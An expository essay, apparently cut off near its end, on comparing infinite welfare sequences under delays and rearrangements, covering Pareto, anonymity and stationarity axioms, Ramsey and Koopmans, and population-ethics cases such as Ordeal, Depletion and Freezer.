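# Comparing Infinite Welfare Sequences When Entries Are Shifted in Time

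## Infinite welfare sequences and the ways their entries can move

A welfare sequence is an infinite list of numbers, u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, ...). Each number gives the welfare at one position, which can stand for a period of time, a generation or a person, and zero marks a neutral level. Welfare economists and moral philosophers use these sequences to compare futures that have no fixed end. Some of the hardest pairs to rank contain the same welfare levels in the same order, but one future starts a period later than the other. For example, adding a neutral period to the front of (1, 1, 1, ...) gives (0, 1, 1, 1, ...). Writers disagree about whether the later start makes the future worse and, if so, by how much.

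The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives a practical reason to assume an endless future. A planner who stopped the calculation at some year T would still have to decide how much to leave for whoever lives after T, which requires evaluating the years after T. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, adds that the difficulty remains even if the future is certain to be finite, because its expected length can still be infinite when the yearly risk of extinction declines over time.

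### Why ordinary totals fail

A utilitarian ranks finite lists by adding up their entries. (1, 1, 1, 1) totals 4 and (0, 1, 1, 1) totals 3, so the first list is better by one unit. If both lists continue with 1s forever, the running totals of the first are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and those of the second are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Both grow past every finite number, so both sums are infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Bostrom notes in *Infinite Ethics* that, in standard cardinal arithmetic, adding or subtracting a finite quantity leaves an infinite one unchanged. Larger differences are lost too. (2, 2, 2, ...) also sums to infinity, although it is better than (1, 1, 1, ...) at every time. Some sequences have no total, finite or infinite, such as (1, −2, 3, −4, ...), whose running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on never settle.

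None of this arises when the sums are finite. In *Infinite Utilitarianism*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) compare such sequences by their ordinary totals, so (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), which adds up to 1, is better than (0.9, 0, 0, ...).

Averages distinguish some sequences that totals do not. The average of (2, 2, 2, ...) is 2 and that of (1, 1, 1, ...) is 1. But (0, 1, 1, ...) also has a long-run average of 1, so averages don't reflect the welfare lost by starting a period later. Discounting does reflect that loss. If each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, (1, 1, 1, ...) is worth 10 and (0, 1, 1, ...) is worth 9. However, discounting also makes identical welfare count for less merely because it comes later, and many of the writers who worry about infinite sequences do so because they refuse to accept this.

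### Four changes to a sequence

Suppose a benefit worth 5 arrives in period 2 instead of period 1, and welfare is 0 in every other period. The sequence (5, 0, 0, ...) becomes (0, 5, 0, ...). This change is called a swap because the entries at positions 1 and 2 trade places, while all other entries stay the same.

A delay puts a 0 at the front of a sequence and moves every other entry back one place, so u becomes (0, u) = (0, u₁, u₂, ...). Delaying (1, 2, 3, ...) gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...), which differs from the original in every position.

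Delaying a whole sequence by one period differs from swapping its first two entries, although both turn (5, 0, 0, ...) into (0, 5, 0, ...). The results match only because every entry after the 5 is zero. When the later entries are ones, swapping turns (5, 1, 1, 1, ...) into (1, 5, 1, 1, ...), whereas delaying turns it into (0, 5, 1, 1, ...), which contains a zero that the original did not.

No finite number of swaps can reproduce a delay unless welfare is zero from some position onward. Finitely many swaps affect only finitely many positions, so the running totals are unchanged after the last of these. A delay lowers the running total at position n by uₙ, since the first n entries of (0, u) are a zero followed by the first n − 1 entries of u. Finitely many swaps can therefore produce the delayed sequence only if uₙ is zero from some position onward.

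Spreading entries out changes a sequence more drastically than delaying them. Inserting a neutral period after every good one turns (1, 1, 1, ...) into (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The original entries all remain in the same order, but the hundredth 1 is now at position 199 and the thousandth at position 1,999. A delay moves every entry by one place, whereas spreading moves later entries further and further, without limit. The first 100 positions now hold 50 units of welfare instead of 100. Ord gives an even sparser example, with a 1 only at the positions that are square numbers, (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, ...), where the first 100 positions hold 10 units.

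The remaining change is a rearrangement of infinitely many entries. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and so on forever turns (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Each step is an ordinary swap, but there is no last step. An infinite rearrangement can also raise the entry at one position without lowering the entry at any other, which no finite rearrangement can do. Suppose the ones in (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) move from positions 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, ... to positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, ..., and the zeros move from positions 2, 4, 6, ... to positions 4, 6, 8, .... The result is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Position 2 has gained a unit and no position has lost one, even though no entry was added or removed.

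### Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity and Stationarity

Most of the argument about these changes depends on three requirements that a ranking of sequences might meet. In what follows, u ≻ v means that u is better than v, u ~ v means that u and v are equally good, and u ≽ v means that u is at least as good as v.

Under *Strong Pareto*, u ≻ v if uₙ ≥ vₙ for every n and uₙ > vₙ for at least one n. The principle is meant to make every position count, even though each is only one among infinitely many. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* points out that without a safeguard like this, a planner could starve the first generation to permanently improve life for later ones, and treat the first generation's loss as negligible. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend the more cautious *Weak Pareto*, under which u is better than v if u has more welfare at every position.

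*Finite Anonymity* requires that u ~ v whenever v results from u by rearranging finitely many entries. It is enough to require this for swaps of two entries, because repeated swaps produce every finite rearrangement. The motive is impartiality between times or generations. A benefit of 5 is worth as much in period 2 as in period 1, so (5, 0, 0, ...) ~ (0, 5, 0, ...). Discounting by a factor of 0.9 per period violates this, since the two sequences then have values of 5 and 4.5.

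*Stationarity* is the condition that, for any number c, u ≽ v if and only if (c, u) ≽ (c, v). If two futures have the same welfare in the first period, that period should make no difference to which is better. Suppose a planner prefers an extra unit now to two extra units next period, and so ranks (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) above (1, 3, 1, 1, ...). By Stationarity, the planner must also rank (1, 2, 1, 1, ...) above (1, 1, 3, 1, ...). The condition is attractive because it keeps choices consistent over time. A planner who applies the same ranking afresh once the shared first period has passed has no reason to reverse the choice.

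Stationarity concerns two sequences that are both delayed. It does not imply shift invariance, the requirement that u and (0, u) be equally good. For example, discounted totals satisfy Stationarity, but every delay of (1, 1, 1, ...) lowers its total.

In *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) list four utilitarian rules that meet all three requirements, so the requirements are consistent. None of the four rules ranks every pair of sequences because, as Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) recount in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, complete rankings that satisfy Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity exist, but nobody can construct one explicitly.

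Stationarity is the most contested of the three. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, argue that it conflicts with equal treatment. If the present generation must have some weight, less remains for all later generations. Stationarity applies the same division in every later period, so more distant generations receive less and less weight. Their theorems apply to rankings that a single numerical welfare function can represent, which excludes the four rules in Jonsson and Voorneveld's list.

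### Why shift invariance conflicts with Strong Pareto

Let u = (1, 1, 1, ...). Delaying u by one position gives (0, u) = (0, 1, 1, ...). The two sequences differ only at position 1, where u has 1 and (0, u) has 0. Strong Pareto implies that u is better, but shift invariance implies that the two are equally good, so no ranking can satisfy both.

The proof uses neither Finite Anonymity nor Stationarity, and it holds even if the two sequences have no totals. Anyone who wants delays never to matter must therefore drop Strong Pareto, as some rules do, or stop comparing positions in order. Replacing Strong Pareto with Weak Pareto does not avoid the conflict, because the increasing sequence (1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ...) is higher at every position than its delay (0, 1/2, 3/4, ...).

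Whether a delay makes a sequence better or worse depends on the welfare it postpones. If u is constant at a, Strong Pareto makes (0, u) worse than u when a is positive and better when a is negative. For example, (0, −1, −1, ...) is better than (−1, −1, −1, ...). Jonsson and Voorneveld note that a constant sequence is better than its postponed version whenever the inserted entry is below a. Inserting a itself leaves the sequence unchanged.

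For many other sequences, Strong Pareto alone cannot rank the original against its delayed version. Delaying (3, 1, 1, 1, ...), for example, gives (0, 3, 1, 1, ...), which is lower at position 1 but higher at position 2. By Finite Anonymity, swapping the first two entries of the delayed sequence gives an equally good sequence, (3, 0, 1, 1, ...). Strong Pareto ranks (3, 1, 1, 1, ...) above this swapped sequence, so the original is also better than the delayed one.

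Even that is not enough for (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), because the delayed sequence (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) is alternately lower and higher at every position. The argument here relies on Stationarity. Call the original u and the delayed sequence v, so that v = (0, u) and u = (1, v). Suppose v were at least as good as u. By Stationarity, (0, v) would be at least as good as (0, u), which is v. Then (0, v) would also be at least as good as u, which is (1, v). But (1, v) is better than (0, v) by Strong Pareto. So if the two sequences are comparable at all, the one that starts with 1 is better. Some economists would rather call the two equal, since each is an infinite rearrangement of the other, but they would then have to give up Strong Pareto or Stationarity.

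### Where the problem arose

The economists' version goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who asked how much of its income a nation should save. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) assumed a community that goes on forever and did not discount later enjoyments, because he considered discounting "ethically indefensible". Since an undiscounted total over all time need not be finite, he instead added up the amount by which enjoyment at each moment falls short of "bliss", the highest obtainable rate. If the community approaches bliss fast enough, the total shortfall is finite, and the best plan is the one that makes it smallest.

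Ramsey's paper also calculates the utility lost to a delay, using reasoning that Ramsey credits to John Maynard Keynes. If a community that saves £z a year saves £1 less, it needs an extra 1/z of a year to reach the same capital, so its whole later path comes 1/z of a year late. It loses that much time at bliss and gains that much at its present rate of enjoyment. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year spends £200, which yields 3 units of utility a year, and saves £300; bliss is 8 units a year. Saving a pound less postpones everything by 1/300 of a year. The family loses the difference of 5 units a year for that time, or 1/60 of a unit, which is also about what an extra pound of spending is worth to it. The inserted time is not neutral in this case, since the loss depends on how far utility during that time falls below bliss.

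Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, shifted the discussion from saving plans to the ranking itself. The paper introduced stationarity and combined it with continuity, sensitivity, the absence of complementarity between periods, and the existence of a best and a worst program. Together these postulates imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, at least for broad classes of programs. Koopmans later wrote, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that no utility function over all consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy the other reasonable postulates. On Koopmans's account, Ramsey avoided this conflict by considering only paths that approach bliss quickly enough.

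Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined how much impatience follows from several sets of axioms. Later writers most often cite his result on continuity, roughly the condition that tiny changes at every position should not change the ranking abruptly. As Greinecker and Nielsen state it, no continuous ranking can both satisfy the Pareto criterion and be indifferent to finite rearrangements.

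Philosophers came to the problem separately. Lauwers and Vallentyne credit Segerberg with discovering it independently in 1976 and proposing a solution, and Nelson with rediscovering it in 1991. Philosophers often took the positions to be people rather than periods, so the order of the list is much less obvious than it was for Ramsey.

### What to compare, and how to add the differences

The list (0, 1, 2, 3, ...) can be made from (1, 2, 3, ...) either by putting a neutral period in front or by taking one unit of welfare away from every position. Ord points out that a theory cannot treat these cases differently using the numbers alone, and concludes that a theory which keeps any version of Pareto must count the shifted sequence as worse. A reader who thinks that only the second case involves a loss first needs to know which time, person or generation in one world corresponds to which in the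 other, and the list does not include this information.

The second question is how to add up the differences once the comparison is fixed. If we match positions in order and subtract (0, u) from u, then for u = (1, 1, 1, ...) the differences are 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., which sum to 1. For u = (1, 2, 3, ...) the differences are 1, 1, 1, ..., and the total is infinite again. For u = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) they are 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., and the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

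## Deciding what the positions stand for

Several different changes can turn (1, 2, 3, ...) into (0, 1, 2, 3, ...). In a world where one person is born each period and lives for only that period, the first sequence could describe Ann living in period 1 with welfare 1, Ben in period 2 with welfare 2, Cleo in period 3 with welfare 3, and so on forever.

In the loss case, everyone ends up one unit worse off. Ann has 0, Ben has 1 and Cleo has 2, and each lives at the same time as they would have otherwise.

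In *the addition*, one more person, Zoe, lives in the period before Ann's and has welfare 0. Nobody else is affected. A list of people's welfare in order of birth now starts with Zoe's 0, followed by Ann's 1.

In the delay case, period 1 is empty, and Ann lives in period 2, Ben in period 3 and Cleo in period 4. Their lives are otherwise unchanged.

To compare the two worlds, we need a matching, which is a rule for pairing items in one world with items in the other. Matching by time pairs each period with the same period in the other world. Matching by person pairs Ann with Ann and Ben with Ben, even if they live at different times in the two worlds.

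| Change | Matched by time | Matched by person |
|---|---|---|
| The loss | Every period has one unit less | Every person has one unit less |
| The addition | No period has more or less | Nobody has more or less; Zoe exists in only one world |
| The delay | Every period has one unit less | Nobody has more or less |

Under both matchings, the loss is a change for the worse, and the addition is neutral provided that a life at level zero adds nothing. The addition looks like a loss in the lists only because Zoe's arrival renumbers everyone, so a place-by-place comparison sets Zoe against Ann, Ann against Ben, and Ben against Cleo. The matchings give different results for the delay, which is as bad as the loss if periods matter in themselves but not bad at all if people matter.

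### What the bare sequences leave out

Ord concludes that a theory which keeps Pareto must rank the delay as a change for the worse, along with the loss. This is correct if the sequences are treated only as lists of numbers, because both changes produce the same list.

The worlds contain more information than the lists. Suppose we record each world in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each period. In the original world, Ann's row has a 1 in column 1, Ben's has a 2 in column 2, and so on down the diagonal. The loss lowers each of these entries by one. The delay moves each entry one column to the right without changing its value. Adding up the rows gives (0, 1, 2, ...) for the loss and (1, 2, 3, ...) for the delay. Adding up the columns gives (0, 1, 2, ...) for both, so we lose the difference if we keep only the column totals.

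So Ord's conclusion holds for theories in which the positions in a sequence stand for periods of time. A theory that applies Pareto to people can rank the loss as worse because it leaves everyone with less, but it need not rank the delay as worse, since the delay leaves nobody with less.

Keeping track of people raises a problem, however, because people do not come in a fixed order. Suppose infinitely many people gain a unit and infinitely many lose one. If we list gainers and losers alternately, the running total of the changes goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. If we list two gainers for every loser, the total grows without limit, although the people and their gains and losses are the same. Ord, whose method adds up entries in sequence, does not see how to apply it to a set of people and instead turns to welfare spread through space. In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), the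 philosopher Amanda Askell objects to economists who read each entry of a sequence as one person's welfare. She argues that they have no justification for putting people in order unless birth order matters morally, which she finds quite implausible.

### Times against people

In a finite world, total welfare is the same whether the positions stand for times or people. Askell imagines five people, born on the same day, who each enjoy 10 units of welfare a year for 50 years. Adding up by year gives 50 units a year for 50 years, or 2,500. Adding up by person gives 500 units for each of five people, also 2,500. In an infinite world, the two methods can give different answers about whether things are going well or badly.

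The best-known cases come from *Infinite Utility* (Cain 1995), which replies to Peter Vallentyne's proposal that one action produces more utility than another if its cumulative total is always greater from some time onward. In the first case, infinitely many immortal people are spread through an infinite space, and a sphere one foot across grows by a foot a year. Everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside it is happy. At any time only finitely many people are inside, so the world contains infinitely more happiness than suffering up to that time. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone, so each person is happy for at most a finite time and then suffers forever. Vallentyne's test ranks this world above one in which people suffer outside the sphere and are happy inside it.

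The total for each life and the total for each month can have opposite signs even when no one is immortal. In Cain's second case, a population starts with one person and triples every month, and everyone lives for eighty years and one month. A month with a headache is worth −1 and a month without one is worth 1. Suppose that everyone has a headache for the first month of life and never again. Each life then has one bad month and 960 good ones, for a total of 959. But because the population grows so fast, people in their first month always outnumber everyone else by at least two to one, so every monthly total is negative. If people instead have one good month followed by eighty years of headaches, each life is worth −959 and every monthly total is positive.

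Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, uses a version of the problem called Ordeal, in which every period is negative and every life is positive. It is possible to build such a world with only one birth per period. Each person lives for two periods, a bad one and then a slightly better than compensating one:

| Person | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
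| 1 | −1 | 2 | | | | 1 |
| 2 | | −3 | 4 | | | 1 |
| 3 | | | −5 | 6 | | 1 |
| 4 | | | | −7 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | | | | | −9 | 1, after 10 in period 6 |
| Total for the period | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The column totals for this world are (−1, −1, −1, ...) and the row totals are (1, 1, 1, ...). Compared with a world in which everyone is always at zero, Ordeal is worse according to Strong Pareto applied to periods and better according to Strong Pareto applied to people. This conflict depends on there being no last period. If the world stopped after period 4, person 4 would never receive the 8, and the column totals and row totals would both sum to −4.

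It is hard to justify judging by periods here, because everyone who ever lives in Ordeal has a life worth having, and the bad column totals are bad for no one. Cain regards the person-by-person answer as clear for the same reason, but does not dismiss times altogether. If the people around the growing sphere are mortals with eighty-year lives, infinitely many lives go well and infinitely many go badly, whether the sphere contains the suffering or the happiness. Person-by-person totals therefore do not settle which is better. Cain thinks it preferable, at least at first glance, to confine the suffering to the sphere, so that happiness stays ahead of suffering as history goes on. Order in time would then decide cases that a comparison of lives leaves open.

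Cain also raises a problem for any method that relies on times. According to relativity theory, observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Suppose a world contains an endless series of good events, each worth 1, and an endless series of bad events, the first worth −1/2 and the rest worth −1. In one frame of reference, each good event coincides with the bad event of the same number, so the totals by time are (1/2, 0, 0, ...). In another frame, the first bad event happens alone and each later one coincides with the good event numbered one lower, so the totals are (−1/2, 0, 0, ...). Changing the frame delays the good series by one step relative to the bad series, so the same world counts as better than nothing in the first frame and worse than nothing in the second.

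### When the two worlds contain different people

Matching by person works for the delay only because the story stipulates that Ann, Ben and Cleo exist in both worlds. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argues that real delays change who exists. Each of us grew from a particular pair of cells, so anyone not conceived within a month of their actual conception would never have existed. If everything in the world happened a year later, other people would be born instead. Their lives might be just as good as Ann's and Ben's, but nobody would exist in both worlds, so we could not match them by person.

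The same thing happens in Parfit's case Depletion. A community can conserve certain resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Jonsson considers an endless version, with (2, 2, 2, ...) for conserving and (3, 3, 1, 1, ...) for depleting. If the two populations have no members in common, nobody is better or worse off under either policy, so matching by person cannot rank the policies. The method does no better if the people in the first position exist either way, because it then favors depletion. Those people gain a unit, and nobody loses, since everyone born later has a life worth living and would otherwise not have existed.

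Most people who think about Depletion conclude that it is worse, and Parfit asks whether it matters that it is worse for nobody. He tests this with a choice between two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. One would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and treat those who have it. The other would test women who plan to conceive, and advise those with a different condition to wait two months until it disappears. With either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the disability instead of with it. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for particular children, whom treatment would have helped, but cancelling the other tests would be worse for no child, since waiting two months would have produced a different child.

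Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. Cancelling either one would leave the same number of disabled children, and those in one group would be no worse off than those in the other. Doctors could have helped one group, but this does not make its members' lives harder if they never learn of it. This is the No Difference View, which holds that a drop in the quality of life is equally bad whether it makes the same people worse off or means that worse-off people exist in place of better-off ones.

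Jonsson uses the No Difference View to argue for a third kind of position, besides times and people. If it does not matter whether the better-off person and the worse-off person are the same individual, a comparison of two worlds need not follow individuals. It can pair each person with whoever is born at the same time in the other world. The positions are then "people at times". A person at a time is whoever is born at that time, rather than a particular individual, much as "the next prime minister" means whoever wins the election. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* reading. *Voices from another world* (Hare 2007) had already applied the idea of what is good *de dicto* for someone to cases in which our choices determine who exists.

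If positions stand for people at times, we can rank both of the cases that cause trouble for the other candidates. In Ordeal, each position holds a whole life, so the sequence is (1, 1, 1, ...) and the world is a good one. In Depletion, every position in one world has a counterpart in the other. Subtracting the sequence for depleting from the one for conserving gives −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, ..., and the running difference, the sum of these entries so far, is −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... Conserving is ahead from position 5 onward, and its lead grows without limit. Strong Pareto alone does not rank the two, since each is higher at some positions, but any rule based on a permanent lead in the running difference favours conserving.

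The positions also have an order, because births do. This removes the difficulty about listing people, if one accepts some role for birth order. Askell considers it implausible that birth order could matter morally. A defender can answer that it settles only how to add up infinitely many differences and gives no one's welfare extra weight. This defence is weakened by the fact that the order of addition can decide whether the total converges. Under relativity, observers in relative motion can also disagree about the order of distant births, just as they do about Cain's good and bad events.

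#### How far the No Difference View supports this

Parfit discusses the *de dicto* reading and warns against expecting too much from it. Suppose a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now, and we tell her that waiting would be better for her child. This is true if "her child" means whichever child she has, but false of the child she actually goes on to have, who would not have existed if she had waited. We therefore cannot support the advice with the familiar principle that we should not make particular people worse off. Parfit instead proposes that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. Counterparts need a similar defence, because depletion can be worse for "the person born in period 3" without being worse for any particular person.

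The No Difference View gives us a reason to stop matching people by identity, but it does not support matching them by time of birth instead. In Parfit's examples, the two children we compare are born at different times. The women in the second medical programme wait two months, and the girl would have waited several years. We compare the children because they have the same mother. If we required the same date of birth, neither child would have a counterpart.

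Not everyone accepts the No Difference View. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, says he had assumed that most people would come to accept it, but that this is "not yet true". Some still think that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one. Many others hold a Two-Tier View, on which we have reason to prevent a lower quality of life whether or not any particular person would be worse off, but a weaker reason if no one would be. A ranking of worlds based on this view would have to depend on who the people are as well as when they are born, because a drop from 2 to 1 would count for more if the same person existed in both worlds. Parfit kept the No Difference View to the end, but came to think he had made a bad mistake in basing it on principles that do not mention benefits or harms to people.

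### Freezer: the same people in a different order

Matching by person and matching by time of birth can conflict if the same people could be born at different times, as frozen embryos would allow. Askell describes a choice between two futures with the same inhabitants, all of whom grow from fertilised eggs that can be incubated at any time. In the first future, three people are born in each generation and each has welfare 1. In the second, one person is born in each generation and has welfare 2, because there are more resources per person. The totals by generation are (3, 3, 3, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...), so the first future is better for every generation, but it is worse for every person, since each has welfare 1 instead of 2.

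Askell objects to economists' habit of treating generations as positions without specifying who belongs to them. She points out that a generation is just the set of people who exist during a certain period, so generations are really times. But the case is also awkward for the view that positions are people at particular times. For each date of birth, the crowded future contains three lives at welfare level 1 and the other contains one life at level 2. Adding up by date of birth favours the crowded future, although everyone would be better off in the other one.

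Jonsson considers an objection of this type, under the name Freezer, and maintains that people at times are the right positions all the same. To see what someone who accepts the No Difference View can say in reply, it helps to take a case with one birth per period. Let the lives in world U have welfare

(1, 2, 1/2, 4, 1/4, 8, ...),

so that each of the numbers ..., 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, ... appears exactly once. World V has twice as much in every position:

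(2, 4, 1, 8, 1/2, 16, ...).

If the same people are born in the same order in both worlds, everyone has twice as much welfare in V as in U, and V is better. Now suppose the freezer is used to change the order in which people are born in V, and call the result V′. The sequence is the same as in V, but everyone has half the welfare they had in U. The person born first in V′ had 4 in U and now has 2, the second had 8 and now has 4, the third had 2 and now has 1, and so on.

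A person-based Pareto principle therefore implies that V is better than U, and U is better than V′. But V and V′ contain the same lives at the same times and differ only in who lives which life. If that makes no difference, V and V′ are equally good, which contradicts this ranking. So the No Difference View, applied to infinitely many people at once, is inconsistent with the principle that a world is worse if everyone in it is worse off.

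Freezer therefore shows that the people-at-times view is only as secure as a very strong form of the No Difference View, but it doesn't refute the view. The intuition that a loss for everyone must be a loss overall is very strong, but anyone who accepts the No Difference View without restriction already has to give it up in some infinite cases, whether or not they match people by date of birth. The conflict can't arise in a finite world, because doubling every entry in a finite list of positive numbers doubles the total, so reshuffling the doubled entries can't leave everyone with half as much. Our confidence in the principle may therefore come from finite cases, but so may our confidence in the No Difference View, which Parfit supported with examples about a thousand children a year and not with an infinite reshuffling. Askell keeps the principle about people and accepts that, combined with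 other axioms, it implies that most infinite worlds cannot be ranked against each other.

### People at times and the cost of a delay

We can return to Ann, Ben and Cleo, assuming for now that we can identify the same date in both worlds. After the delay, nobody is born in period 1, Ann's old place. Ann, with welfare 1, is born in Ben's old place, so her counterpart is Ben, who had 2. Ben's counterpart is Cleo, and so on. If we count the empty place as 0, every position is one unit lower, just as if everyone had lost a unit. Letting positions stand for people at times therefore gives the same result as matching by person in Ordeal and the same result as matching by time in the delay. It makes no difference to Zoe's case, because she fills a place that was empty before, and a neutral life there has the same value as an empty place.

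The argument that the delay is harmless because Ann and the others are no worse off assumes that the same people are born a period later. A reader who accepts that argument may find this result poor. If the delay lasts a year and different people are born, we cannot say of anyone that they are no worse off, but matching by date of birth still gives an answer.

Much depends on the empty first position that a delay creates. Delaying (1, 1, 1, ...) by one period gives (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), which differs from the original only at position 1. Nobody born after the delay has a worse life than their counterpart; the world merely lacks a happy person in period 1. The No Difference View does not address this, since it concerns whether it matters *which* people exist, not whether it is good that *more* people exist. Parfit treats the second question as harder, with some people answering yes, others no,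 and others undecided. One could reply that the delay does not reduce the number of people, which is infinite either way. Still, by the end of any given period, one fewer person has been born.

Someone who denies that extra happy people make a world better can therefore deny that delaying (1, 1, 1, ...) makes it worse, even if they match people by date of birth. This is harder to deny for (1, 2, 3, ...), because everyone born from period 2 onward is one unit worse off than their counterpart in the original sequence.

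The length of the shift also causes a problem, because actual births can happen at any moment, not just in the numbered periods used so far. Suppose everyone is born one second earlier, and their lives are otherwise the same. If counterparts must be born at exactly the same moment, and no two births are exactly a second apart, nobody in either world has a counterpart in the other. Jonsson concedes that cases like this call for a "more fluid concept" than that of a person born at a precise time.

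How much a delay matters depends on how flexibly we define a position. One option is to ignore dates and match people by birth order, the first-born with the first-born and the second-born with the second-born. The one-second shift then makes no difference, but neither does a delay of any other length, since Ann is the first-born before and after. Adding Zoe, however, counts as making things much worse. She takes Ann's place as the first-born, Ann takes Ben's, and so on, so every position has one unit less, although nobody who already existed is affected.

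Another option is to match people by calendar year. This counts the full loss from a year's delay but no loss from most one-second delays. A year's delay consists of 31,536,000 successive one-second delays, so if each of these left the world equally good, the year's delay would too. At least one of them must therefore make a difference. If one person is born each year, at noon on 1 July, the first 15.9 million or so one-second delays change nothing. The next one moves every birth into the following calendar year and accounts for the entire loss.

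## Matching positions between two possible worlds

So far we have assumed that we can identify the same date in two different worlds. For "a year later" to mean anything, both worlds must contain something from which we can measure the year.

### Measuring from a shared past

Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, locates positions relative to past events. An agent who chooses between two actions cannot change the past, so the two outcomes have the same history up to the moment of choice. The procedure starts by pairing the positions of events in that history. For example, Magna Carta is signed in both outcomes, and Wilkinson treats the place and time of the signing in each as one position, Runnymede in 1215.

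The second step extends the pairing to the future. Each future position can be identified by its distances in space and time from four past events that do not lie in one plane. Its counterpart in the other outcome is the position at the same distances from the same four events. This agrees with ordinary speech, in which "one metre in front of me, one second from now" refers to the same point whatever the speaker does next. Wilkinson claims only that we should treat the paired positions as equivalent when we evaluate the outcomes, not that they are literally identical.

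We can now say exactly what it means for a present choice to cause a delay. Suppose a government can found a settlement at once or wait a year, and the settlement will produce one unit of welfare a year forever. The two outcomes share the same past up to the decision, so "the first year after the decision" refers to the same year in both. Founding the settlement at once gives (1, 1, 1, ...) and waiting gives (0, 1, 1, ...), so the outcomes differ only in that year. Counting from the founding would make the two sequences identical, but we cannot count from it because it is not part of the shared past.

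The same method handles a delay of any length. If the settlement produces welfare evenly through the year, waiting one second loses one second's worth of welfare, and the loss grows steadily to one unit as the wait grows to a year. The loss no longer jumps suddenly, as it did when people were matched by calendar year, because the positions are now moments rather than births.

A shared past is less useful for matching people. Wilkinson suggests identifying people across outcomes by whatever makes someone the same person from one day to the next. If this is physical continuity, a person in one outcome is the same as a person in another only if they share some history. Everyone alive at the time of the choice then has a counterpart, but people conceived long afterwards may have none.

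### Worlds with different pasts

The procedure cannot match two worlds that have no events in common. Wilkinson thinks this does not matter in practice, because no agent will ever have to choose between such worlds. He requires a ranking to be "minimally complete", meaning that it compares the possible outcomes of every decision that some agent will actually face. Such a ranking can still leave many other pairs of worlds unranked.

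The method applies to more than decisions, because any two histories that diverge at some moment share their earlier events, whether or not anyone caused the divergence. For example, we can ask whether it would have been better for an ice age to end a year later, even though nobody could have made that happen.

Ignorance about the past is not a serious obstacle either. A planner who does not know which of two pasts is real can compare the available actions assuming one past, then compare them again assuming the other. In each comparison, the outcomes share the same past. If the two comparisons favour different actions, the planner has to weigh a gain against a loss. This requires knowing how large each is, but not matching dates in one past with dates in the other.

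A harder case is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, including past events. For example, a woman's decision to give to charity might be evidence that her mother, who had a similar character, also gave, so the outcomes she considers would differ in their pasts. Wilkinson acknowledges this exception in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* and sets it aside by comparing only how things turn out after the act. That restriction is fair for ranking outcomes, but it does not help someone who follows evidential decision theory and must weigh the prospects before acting.

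Even so, two pasts that differ in some events usually share many others, and the procedure needs only four of them. The procedure fails if different choices of the four events lead to different matchings. Suppose that history in world A began ten years ago and that every year from then on is worth 1. World B contains the same events in the same order, with an empty year added after the first five. If we measure from the beginning of history, A is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...) and B is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, ...), so B is worse by one unit. If we instead measure from last year's events, the first five years of history come a year earlier in B than in A. B then has a unit eleven years ago, when A had not begun, and lacks a unit six years ago. These differences cancel, so B is as good as A by Finite Anonymity.

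No present choice could produce this pair, so Wilkinson's claim holds for decisions as most people understand them. But the claim does not show that every pair of worlds has a correct matching. For A and B, whether the extra year counts as a loss depends on which shared event we treat as fixed.

### Histories without a first moment

If two worlds have no events in common but each has a first moment, we could agree to match them from that moment. We cannot do this for histories that extend forever in both directions, because they have no first moment. Let u be a history with welfare 1 in every even-numbered year and 0 in every odd-numbered year, and let v be the same history shifted one year later.

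| Year | ... | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | ... | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ... |
| v | ... | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ... |

This delay does not insert a zero anywhere, and moving u a year earlier also gives v. If we add one to every date, u has its ones in odd years and v has its ones in even years, so each history now looks as the other did before. Suppose a rule ranks u above v and ignores how we label the years. It must still rank u above v under the new dates, but because the two histories have swapped patterns, it must also rank v above u. This is a contradiction, and the same reasoning excludes ranking v above u. The two histories are therefore either equally good or incomparable.

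Running totals don't favour either history. If we add up the differences between u and v from year −n to year n, the totals are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on as n grows. If we start from year 1 and work outwards, they are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on.

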